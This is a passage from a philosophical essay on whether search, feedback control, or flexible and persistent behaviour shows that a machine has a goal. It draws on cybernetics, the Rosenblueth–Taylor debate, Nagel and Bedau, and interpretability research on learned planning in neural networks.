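The term "goal test" makes it easier to believe that the program has a goal. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned other researchers about this effect, with "GOAL" and "UNDERSTAND" as his two examples. In a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he says that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question until proven innocent, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" instead, and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 did part of what understanding involves. According to Ireson-Paine's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

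We can apply his advice to breadth-first search by renaming the procedure P1, its queue L2 and its goal test G0034. P1 takes an item from L2 and applies G0034 to it. If the result is 1, P1 stops and returns a path. Otherwise it adds the item's new neighbours to L2 and repeats. We can still prove that on any finite graph P1 returns a path to an item that passes G0034 if there is one, and reports failure if there is not. The proof shows that P1 is a search procedure, but not that it is looking for anything. Anyone who felt sure that it was looking for something until the names changed was probably relying on the names.

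However, renaming a system's parts cannot show that the system has no goals. If a woman is looking for her keys, an anatomist could number the parts of her brain and describe their activity without using any mental words, and she would still be looking for her keys. McDermott's test shows that the names used in a program are a bad reason to believe it has a goal, so anyone who believes it has one needs a better reason.

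### Gradient descent

Computer scientists sometimes use "search" for a procedure that has no goal test. Gradient descent, which is used to train most neural networks, adjusts a set of numbers in small steps, in the direction that reduces a measure of error. People often describe it as searching for good values for those numbers.

A simple case has a single number, *x*, and an error of (*x* − 3)². The error is lowest when *x* is 3. The slope of the error at any point is 2(*x* − 3), and each step replaces *x* with

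*x* − 0.1 × 2(*x* − 3)

If *x* starts at 0, the first three steps take it to 0.6, 1.08 and 1.464. Further steps bring it closer to 3. The procedure never checks whether it has found the lowest error. It stops after the number of steps the programmer chose, and it would have taken the same steps if there had been a much deeper valley on the far side of a hill. If the error had no lowest point and sloped downwards for ever, the procedure would keep going down without reporting failure.

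Programmers often add a rule that stops gradient descent when the steps become very small. But that rule tests only whether the ground is nearly flat, which it can also be at the bottom of a shallow valley. Programmers may also try the trained network on new examples and start again if it does badly. The whole process then includes a test for success and looks more like a search, but the test is not part of gradient descent. Gradient descent on its own is closer to water running downhill than to either of the procedures on the map.

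### Chess without search

Newell and Simon noticed that a system that knows enough hardly needs to search. Their example was an equation of the form AX + B = CX + D. One could substitute random numbers for X. A better method subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C, and every step leads to the solution. They still counted this as search, with a tree that has only one branch. They concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence.

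A chess endgame table goes further. Such tables now cover every position with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings. The program that builds one works backwards. It starts from all the checkmates, marks the positions from which a player can deliver one, then marks those in which every move lets the opponent do so, and continues until no more positions are won or lost. Suppose the finished table lists a best move for each position. A machine that plays from it reads the board, fetches the listed move and makes it. It will force checkmate wherever checkmate is possible, whatever the opponent does, without considering a single alternative. (Many real tables store results instead of moves, so a program that uses them has to compare the results of the legal moves, which amounts to a search one move deep.)

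A second machine might search through millions of continuations from the same positions and choose the same moves. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell which machine was searching. The time each one took would be a clue, but a programmer could easily make the first machine pause. Whether a system runs a search procedure therefore depends on its internal workings, not its outward behaviour.

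The table contains the results of an enormous search, which explains why it is so accurate. But the machine that plays from it does no searching, just as a tourist using a guidebook does not repeat the author's exploration of the city.

If the table player is trying to win, then a system can try to do something without searching. Likewise, if the homing torpedo is pursuing its target, then a system can pursue something without searching, since the torpedo turns towards the louder side without examining any candidates. Search procedures therefore don't seem necessary for seeking, at least for anyone willing to say that these machines are after something. The example of the program on the map doesn't settle whether they are sufficient.

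### Networks that learn to look ahead

When people have written a program, they can easily find out whether it searches by reading the code. In a neural network, training sets the strengths of a huge number of connections, and nobody writes down what procedure the result should follow. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered whether training might produce a searcher by itself. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A machine that looks up its moves in a table would not count, however well it plays, because it does not search. At the time, no network was known to have learned to search in this way. Researchers have since found some evidence of learned planning, and it is strongest in a puzzle game.

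In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target square. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. The network had no search code and no separate component for predicting what a push would do. The researchers would say that it planned only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

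The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read the network's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a move. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the picture of the board, which suggests that the network was already representing the information. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and in some levels the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers kept the network from moving for the first five steps, its plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

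Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its activations to indicate that it would never enter the short route and would take the first step of the long one. With this change in the last of the network's three layers, it took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random changes of a similar size. In levels where a box could be pushed along either of two routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The method worked less well on boxes in the first layer, where the rate was 56.2%, but the comparison with random changes makes it hard to argue that the researchers only imagined the routes.

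Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Some groups of activations, which they call path channels, each correspond to movement in one direction and become active on the squares where that movement will happen. Learned connections extend a path square by square from the boxes and from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last steps, which lets another path develop. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 of them at random still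 reduced the rate by 41.3%. The researchers found the same main features in four other, separately trained networks.

The network is recognisably searching when it generates candidate paths, rejects some and settles on one that connects a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is an example of what Hubinger's group had in mind. The evidence that it explicitly represents an objective is weaker. They compare the path activations to an estimate of how good each move is. Training penalised the network by 0.1 for every step, so such an estimate should depend on the length of the path, but these activations do not reflect length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they usually connect first. Breadth-first search also finds the route with the fewest roads without comparing lengths, because of the order in which it explores routes. So what an observer would describe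 as "wanting the shortest path" may not be stored anywhere as a preference.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. The network plays strongly even when the search is switched off and it chooses each move in a single pass. It was trained to imitate the tree search's choices, but no search code runs when it plays alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, reports that a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on a set of puzzles. Activations on the square where that later move would land also had an unusually large effect on the network's immediate choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead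 and about more than one line of play, though this varied considerably with the position.

The network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network favoured at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which the correct move was the favourite at some middle layer but not at the end. These positions also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner's group had found. In 97% of them, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move the network chose. The later layers tended to favour safe moves over sacrifices. When the researchers steered the network away from that tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

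A* could not fail in this way, because it stops at the first route that passes its goal test. Leela's network has no step that stops the process when it finds a solution, so it always computes all of its layers. It looks ahead and may well compare alternatives, but it lacks the part of a search procedure that most resembles recognising what one was looking for.

Language models are a harder case, partly because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to predict a later word from a model's activations does not show that the model planned it. A model that only ever counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would be easy to predict in this way, but it would not be planning. For planning, they require an internal representation of the later word that causes the model both to produce that word and to choose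 earlier words that fit it.

One of their tests gives the model the words "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model has to produce "an" before the noun. Of the Qwen-3 models tested this way, the one with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always gave "a". The researchers found internal features that represented the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had got the article wrong.

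Evidence for planning further ahead is mixed, and much of it comes from rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line that ended in "grab it", wrote one that ended in "rabbit". By changing the model's internal representation of the rhyme, the researchers could change both the last word and the words that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom adapted the rest of the line to it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models and could read information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all of them. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information at that point. The others went on using the rhyme word in the first line itself. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1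 to 32 billion parameters. The three studies disagree on how common such planning is, and all their models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A model can plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense without searching. The financial clue activates "accountant", and "accountant" makes "an" more likely, without the model having to generate several nouns and reject all but one. A language-model agent may still search by acting, even if nothing like A* happens inside the model. If it opens four folders in turn looking for a signed lease, each folder is a candidate, and the next command may depend on what the last folder contained. But the list of opened folders doesn't show whether it does, because a script that opened the same four folders regardless of their contents would leave the same list.

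## Purpose defined as control by feedback

A homing torpedo's next move depends on what its last turn achieved, though it has no list of candidates to work through. If it has turned left and the sound is still stronger on the left, it keeps turning. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that purpose in machines and animals can be understood through this kind of dependence. People sometimes cite their paper as the beginning of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. If the proposal is right, an engineer could check whether a torpedo seeks its target without first deciding whether it has a mind.

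### Behaviour seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to study an object through what it does to its surroundings and the outside events that affect it. They left its inner structure to another kind of study, which they called functional. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. A falling stone, a ticking clock and a person typing a letter all behave in this sense. Because this definition covers nearly everything, they divided behaviour four times, each time keeping one branch and dividing it again.

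| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a cat running | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Is the behaviour directed at a goal? | Purposeful: a homing torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal change the behaviour on the way? | Feedback: a homing torpedo | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
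| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat cutting off a mouse | Not predictive: an amoeba following a source |

The last division interested them most. During the war Wiener and Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which have to point at where a plane will be when the shell arrives. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" grades prediction into orders by how much must be foreseen. A cat chasing a mouse predicts only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Its authors suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in being capable of higher orders of prediction.

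Machines and animals can belong to the same class under this scheme, however different they are inside. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) quotes a later paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener, who said that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. A machine built to chase mice, for example, would not have to be made of protein.

### What "may be interpreted" leaves open

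According to the 1943 paper, behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo's goal, for example, would be contact with a ship.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw that readers might find "may be interpreted" too vague to be useful. Someone could interpret a river as heading for the sea, for example. They defended the idea with the case of voluntary action. A woman who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to her mouth, but she doesn't choose which muscles contract. If an experimenter stimulates the part of her brain that controls movement, her arm may move, but the experimenter has not triggered a purpose. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and does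 not depend on anyone's interpretation. Even so, they called their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

This defence fits badly with their method. An observer can see the electrode, which is an outside event acting on the body, but cannot see the woman's decision. If purpose is a fact about what she selects, it lies in the part of the body they had agreed not to examine. Glanville (1995), a later cybernetician, holds in *A Ship without a Rudder* that whether something counts as a goal depends on who is observing. On that view, "the torpedo is seeking a ship" is partly a statement about the person watching it. Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed more than this, because they called some machines *intrinsically* purposeful.

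They did not count a clock or a gun as purposeful. A clock has no final condition to reach. The Hungarian philosopher Edit Rózsahegyi adds that when a wall clock stops at eleven, its hands have reached a final position, but that position explains nothing about how the clock ran before. As for the gun, Rózsahegyi (1969) points out in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* that a person who knows nothing about guns may pull the trigger by accident, and the gun will work the same way whether the bullet hits something or flies off into the air. We can explain how a gun fires without mentioning a target, but to explain the track of a homing torpedo we have to mention the source of the sound, because the rudder moves when the source moves.

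This seems the most convincing part of the 1943 paper. The difference between the gun and the torpedo does not depend on how we describe them, and we can test for it by moving the target.

It is less clear that purpose always requires feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. But they also listed purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for visual signals about the frog's movements to reach the snake's muscles in time to alter the strike. Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" both for a signal from the goal that starts a movement and for signals that keep correcting it.

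That would explain the snake, which presumably saw the frog before it struck, but not the machine in another of their examples, which is set to run into a lamp although it can never detect the lamp's light. If this machine is purposeful because somebody pointed it in the right direction, then an aimed gun should be purposeful too.

### How feedback works

Engineers call it "feedback" when part of a system's output returns to it as input. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to what the system is already doing. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of control devices, gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, where the sound is amplified repeatedly until it becomes a howl. In negative feedback, the returning signal opposes a departure from some condition. When the water in a toilet tank falls, a float drops and opens a valve, and as the water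 rises, the float closes it again.

Suppose that a torpedo is pointing 20 degrees to the right of a ship. At each step it measures its error and turns back by *k* times that amount, so that

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

The error is positive when the torpedo points to the right of the ship and negative when it points to the left.

| *k* | Error in degrees at each step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
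| 0.5 | 20, 10, 5 | The torpedo closes in from one side |
| 1.5 | 20, −10, 5 | It overshoots, by less each time |
| 2.5 | 20, −30, 45 | It overshoots, by more each time |

If *k* is exactly 2, the torpedo swings between 20 and −20 forever. The error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. Real machines often overshoot because a rudder takes time to respond and a heavy body keeps turning after the rudder straightens. Engineers add damping to reduce the swings.

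Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described what happens without enough damping, which is the case shown in the row with *k* at 2.5. A machine following a moving light turns too far. The light then acts on it even more strongly from the other side, so it swings back further than before, and after a few swings it misses the light altogether.

Wiener and Bigelow had noticed the problem in machines. As Nahas recounts, they asked Rosenblueth whether there were patients who, in trying to pick up a pencil, overshoot it and go into an uncontrollable oscillation. He told them at once that there were. Doctors called the condition purpose tremor and often connected it with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he swings his hand more and more widely as the glass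 comes nearer, and the water spills. The 1943 paper's definition of purpose led to a hypothesis that physiologists could investigate, namely that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

The patient is obviously trying to drink, although his errors are growing, so having a purpose cannot be the same as succeeding in reducing an error. Suppose somebody wires a torpedo the wrong way round, so that *k* is −0.5. Its errors are 20, 30 and 45 degrees, the same sizes as when *k* is 2.5. But this torpedo turns away from the ship at every step, while the undamped one always turns towards it and goes too far. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to record which way they turned as well as how far off target they were. The feedback account can therefore deal with the patient, provided that negative feedback means correcting in the right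 direction and not necessarily by the right amount.

Feedback also removes the old objection that purpose would require a future event to cause a present one. In the example, each turn depends only on the error at that moment, not on the hit that may come later. *The Engineering of Purpose* credits the 1943 paper with this explanation, in which present causes have present effects and the chain of causes runs in a circle. Nahas finds the paper harder to interpret because it calls purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". He thinks it most likely that the paper assigned causes to the study of inner workings and purposes to the study of outward behaviour, so that the question of a backward cause could not arise.

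Neither reading requires the future to act on the torpedo, and the future does not act on people either. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) gives the example of a person looking for misplaced car keys. She has a clear goal, but her past experience guides her, not the future event of finding the keys.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

In 1950 Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticised the paper in *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume, complaining that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, and Taylor answered with a rejoinder.

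Some of Taylor's objections concerned definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observes that a perfectly still object "behaves", by the paper's definition, whenever the things around it move. A lamp post, for example, would behave every time a car passed. This objection has little force, because a lamp post supplies no energy to the change, so the paper's first division of behavior already rules it out as purposeful.

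Taylor's remark about the word "correlation" leads to a more serious difficulty. The 1943 paper used the word once, without defining it, and he took it to mean only that two things are related in some way. But nearly everything that stops moving ends up in some relation to something. A rock that rolls down a hill and comes to rest against a fence has a definite position relative to the fence, so by this definition the fence could be called its goal. Taylor suspected that people pick out the goal of a lifeless thing by tacitly bringing in human purposes, as when we say the torpedo's goal is the ship because we know why navies buy torpedoes.

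He also thought the whole idea was superfluous. As *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* summarises the complaint, ordinary causes are enough to explain everything these machines do, so talk of purpose adds nothing. But ordinary causes may also be enough to explain every movement of a woman looking for her keys, so the argument by itself could make talk of her purpose superfluous too. To avoid this, Taylor needed to say what people have that torpedoes lack.

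In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) attributed purpose to machines without reference to their designers. Rózsahegyi reports that they insisted on the machine's own, internal goal. For example, the goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. They also changed their classification to allow for passive things that are purposeful, such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. This change conflicts with common judgment, because when a cheat weights a wheel so that it tends to stop at a certain number, most people would say that the cheat has a purpose and the wheel has none.

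Their best-known example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes at the start, is a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if it had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver.

The man in the road can predict that the car will turn when he turns, whether a person or a machine is steering, and either way he has the same reason to get out of its path. If "the car is after me" means only that the car's movements depend on his in this way, then it is true in both cases.

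But the question is about "the behaviour of the car", and Rosenblueth and Wiener had already chosen a method that ignores what is inside an object. The driver and the mechanism come out alike because of this method, so their likeness cannot show that purpose is nothing more than outward behaviour. The description also includes the purpose from the start. Suppose that the driver wants only to frighten the man and intends to brake at the last moment. The car might follow the same path until then, but its driver would not be trying to run him down. Even if she had a heart attack a second before that moment and never braked, she would still have meant only to frighten him, so Rosenblueth and Wiener could not explain the difference by saying that braking is behaviour too.

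Rosenblueth and Wiener also criticised Taylor for not saying what he meant by purpose. He accepted the criticism, and in his rejoinder he analysed purpose in terms of belief and desire. Roughly, a person acts purposefully when she wants something and acts as she does because she believes that doing so will help to bring it about. He allowed such beliefs to be tacit. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. Taylor added that people need to infer the purposes of others from their behaviour, but usually do not need to infer their own this way. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that having a special way of knowing one's purpose does not show what the purpose consists in.

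Taylor's analysis can be used to decide whether a torpedo is purposeful only if we already know whether it has beliefs and desires. The analysis is also demanding, since a snake that strikes at a frog counts as purposeful only if it wants the frog and believes something about striking. Someone sympathetic to cybernetics could also say that belief and desire are themselves matters of control, so that a desire is roughly a setting and a belief is roughly a reading. Taylor's proposal would then describe the same kind of mechanism as before in more familiar words.

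Both sides were continuing an older American debate. Nahas describes an imaginary creature that the Harvard philosopher and psychologist Edwin Holt devised in 1915. A light-sensitive spot on one side works a fin on the other, so the creature can only turn in circles. With a second spot and fin, arranged the opposite way, it swims towards the light, much as the Mk 24 torpedo turned towards sound. Taylor pointed out that in 1917 Ralph Barton Perry, one of Wiener's teachers at Harvard, had discussed almost the same thesis as Rosenblueth and Wiener's, with thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. But in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects. An agent can expect something that is nowhere near or does not exist.

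### No signal from a missing object

Taylor and, later, the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that the goal may be absent. If behaviour is goal-directed because signals from the goal control it, the goal has to be there to send them. But people look for keys that no longer exist and hunt for unicorns, and neither can send a signal.

Rózsahegyi reports that Scheffler traced the difficulty to the 1943 definition itself. The definition makes the goal a final state, such as the torpedo being in contact with the ship. But the final state comes after the behaviour, so it cannot send the signals that guide the behaviour. The ship sends those signals. If the goal is instead whatever sends the signals, it must be an object that exists throughout the pursuit, so the definition cannot cover a search for something that does not exist.

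Rózsahegyi doubts that the object alone can be the goal. Her evidence comes from Rosenblueth and Wiener's own reply, in which they allowed that one light-sensitive machine may seek light and another avoid it. Both machines receive signals from the same lamp but are built to respond differently, so the goal has to be a relation between the machine and the lamp. This seems right, and it corrects Scheffler's reading of the definition. It does not solve the problem of seeking unicorns, though, since there is no unicorn for the relation to hold with.

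The signals may come from something other than the object sought. When the woman looking for her keys sees an empty drawer and moves on to the next one, she is responding to feedback of a kind, and it comes from the drawer. But to explain why the empty drawer counts as a failure to find keys rather than stamps, we have to mention something about her.

### A target stored inside

An engineer is likely to reply that the target is already inside the machine, as a reference value. In a car's cruise control, the driver sets a speed, the device compares a signal for that speed with one from the speedometer, and the difference changes the flow of fuel. A toilet tank has a cruder version. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that moving the float along its arm changes the level at which the valve closes. When the tank is empty, the water has not yet reached the right level, but the float's setting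 already exists and determines how far the tank will fill.

Defining purpose as control by feedback accounts for goals that are states. A thermostat set to 20 degrees can act before the room reaches that temperature, without any signal from the future. It is less certain whether the definition also accounts for searches for missing objects, such as a ship, because a ship is not a quantity that a device can measure, as temperature is.

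A hypothetical torpedo swims in widening circles at a depth of 50 feet until it detects a sound above a certain loudness, then homes in on the sound by comparing the signals from its left and right hydrophones. Its crew drops it into an empty sea, where it circles until its battery runs out. Most people would be willing to say that it was searching for a ship. Where in the torpedo is that ship represented?

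The homing circuit turns the rudder until the sound is equally loud on the left and right, so its reference value is a difference of zero. But in a silent sea that difference is also zero. If zero were the torpedo's stored target, the torpedo would have reached its goal when there was nothing to find. The depth setting is no better a candidate for the goal, because the torpedo keeps to it even without a ship.

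The torpedo would do better if it stored the loudness it would hear right beside a ship, compared this with the loudness it hears now, and kept circling as long as the difference was large. The absence of a ship would then keep the difference large, and the torpedo would go on searching without any signal from a ship, much as the woman keeps lifting cushions because she has not yet found her keys. This design is a good answer to the claim that feedback cannot account for the search for something absent.

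However, accepting this answer means giving up part of the 1943 programme. Another torpedo could circle because of a clockwork timer and switch to homing when it detected a loud enough noise. With suitable settings, the two would follow the same paths in silence and near ships. Only one would compare the sound it detected with a stored value to determine whether to keep circling, and we would have to open them to find out which. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow meant their definition of purpose to make such inspection unnecessary.

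A defender who wants to keep to outward behaviour could say instead that the torpedo is seeking ships because it *would* turn towards one if one came within range. This works for an empty sea, and for unicorns as well, since a hunter could be ready to chase a unicorn if he saw one. But the torpedo would turn just as readily towards anything else that was loud enough. (Scheffler saw a general problem here, that the same behaviour can fit several goals at once.)

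The same difficulty applies to the stored loudness. It has some features that we expect of a representation, since it is present when the ship is absent and the torpedo acts on how the sound it detects compares with it. But a loud enough decoy would match it as well as a ship does. So would a friendly carrier such as HMS *Biter*, and if the torpedo stores only a loudness, nothing in it makes the carrier the wrong target. A factory noise alarm might store exactly the same number, and nobody would think that the number represented a ship.

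Engineers could make the reference more detailed by storing a recording of the propellers of one class of enemy ship. The torpedo would then ignore most other sounds, but it would still steer toward a loudspeaker playing the recording, so the stored pattern seems to specify anything that sounds like those ships rather than the ships themselves. We could say that the pattern is about the ships because the engineers recorded it from them, but that connection depends on what the engineers did, not on anything the torpedo does with the pattern. A person can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, although neither exists, but if two kinds of ship that nobody ever built would have sounded alike, no stored sound could make a torpedo seek only one of them.

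People also go by appearances. A woman might pick up a key that looks exactly like hers and stop searching. But if it did not turn in her lock, she would realise her mistake and start looking again, because she wants the key to her door and its appearance is only one way of recognising it. When a torpedo reaches a decoy that matches its stored sound, it has no other way to discover that the decoy is not a ship. An engineer could, for example, add a magnetic sensor that detects a steel hull, and have the torpedo resume its search when the sensor finds nothing. A floating steel drum with a loudspeaker inside would fool this torpedo too, and the engineer could add another test. Each addition makes it a little more natural to say that the torpedo is looking for a ship and not just for a certain sound, but it is hard to say which test would make that true.

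## Whether flexible and persistent behaviour shows a goal

A second sensor makes a torpedo harder to fool and lets it reach ships in more situations. Some philosophers thought that having a goal is only this kind of versatility. R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 kept the cybernetic idea that a system's behaviour shows whether it has a goal, but they put less weight on feedback and more on the plasticity and persistence of the behaviour.

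### Plasticity and persistence

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic, or flexible, with respect to an outcome if and only if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, by changing in ways that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it.

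His example is a falcon. Wherever it starts in a grassy field, it heads towards any prey nearby, so its behaviour is plastic with respect to catching prey. It is also persistent, because it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

Nagel stated the idea more formally. He called a system "directively organized" if its parts compensate for each other's changes, as they do in a heated room. The room's temperature depends on how fast heat escapes and how much heat the boiler supplies. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and the room loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoor air. To stay at 20 degrees, it needs 3,000 watts. Then someone opens a window, and the loss doubles to 400 watts per degree. If the boiler's output stayed the same, the room would cool to 12.5 degrees. But the thermostat keeps the boiler on for longer, until it supplies 6,000 watts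 on average, and the room stays near 20.

A thermostat can compensate for only a limited range of changes. If the boiler can supply at most 6,000 watts and the temperature outside falls to zero, the room will cool to 15 degrees whatever the thermostat does. Nagel allowed for such limits by treating a system that can compensate for a wider range of changes as more directively organized, so on his account having a goal is a matter of degree.

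The route planner is plastic but hardly persistent. It can find a route to York from Leeds or from Hull, and it will find another if someone deletes half the roads from the map before it starts. But if a fault altered a stored distance while the program was running, it would carry on with the wrong number. A satnav that works out a new route when the driver misses a turning does compensate for a disturbance, but what it persists towards depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The device alone keeps a usable route on the screen, and only the device and the driver together keep heading for York.

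In its simplest form, the theory is that a system is goal-directed if and only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome. This definition doesn't use words such as "want" and "aim", so if it is correct, it explains goals in terms of ordinary causes. It also makes a machine's goal independent of what its designers intended. Tugby notes that on this theory even a system that came about by accident could have a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener had similarly pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might be organized to kill people its designer never meant to harm.

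### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if someone nudges it on the way, it rolls there from its new position. Its behaviour is therefore plastic and persistent, but few people would say that it is trying to reach the bottom. Nagel conceded that his two conditions fit nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls excluding such cases the equilibrium problem and argues that Nagel and others never solved it.

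Nagel's solution was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any values of the others. He did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau tries several readings, and most of them count some kind of pendulum as goal-directed.

Perhaps the system only needs to have at least two independent variables. This excludes the marble and a simple pendulum, which is a bob swinging on a string of fixed length, but it allows most real pendulums, since their length, mass or air resistance can vary independently of gravity. If the bob hangs from a rubber band, for example, the band's length changes with the temperature, which nobody can work out from the force of gravity. A pendulum hanging from a balloon also passes, because changes in air pressure make the balloon rise and sink, which slightly alters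 the pull of gravity on the bob.

The next reading requires at least two independent forces that *restore* the system to its goal. The rubber and balloon pendulums fail this test because only gravity brings the bob back. The test also fits one of Nagel's favourite examples, in which mammals keep the water content of their blood at about 90% because the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. However, if a pendulum has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the lowest point. This pendulum passes the test, but adding a magnet hardly seems enough to give a pendulum a goal.

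Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, since gravity and magnetism act separately. But it would also exclude one of the systems that Nagel most wanted to include, because the kidneys and the muscles act separately too, each responding only to the amount of water in the blood. Bedau says that some complex equilibrium systems would still meet the requirement.

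Another reading requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. All the pendulums fail this test, because the force that brings the bob back depends on how far something has pushed it. But a working thermostat fails for the same reason, since its persistence comes from matching its response to the disturbance.

Nagel replied in 1977 that we should disregard any match that the system itself brings about. He had in mind the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms, so the match between them comes from how engineers put the parts together and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau answers that this reasoning would make the marble in a bowl count as goal-directed again. Without its sides, the bowl would not return a pushed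 marble, so the match in an intact bowl also depends on how the system is put together.

A last proposal, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between the disturbance and the response must not be simple and direct. The marble fails this test. In reply, Bedau describes a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hung from a balloon above an electromagnet. This pendulum hangs in turn from the bob of another. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature of the rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. These connections are very indirect, but the apparatus seems no closer to having a goal than the simple pendulum.

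A more promising repair would be to require negative feedback. As Tugby points out, marbles and pendulums are not feedback mechanisms. They have nothing like a thermostat's temperature sensor. Bedau says in a note that accounts based on internal mechanisms face similar difficulties, but his pendulum example does not show this. Still, anyone who adopts the feedback requirement has to look inside a system to find out whether it has a goal, and so no longer holds that flexible and persistent behaviour is enough.

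### Bedau's diagnosis

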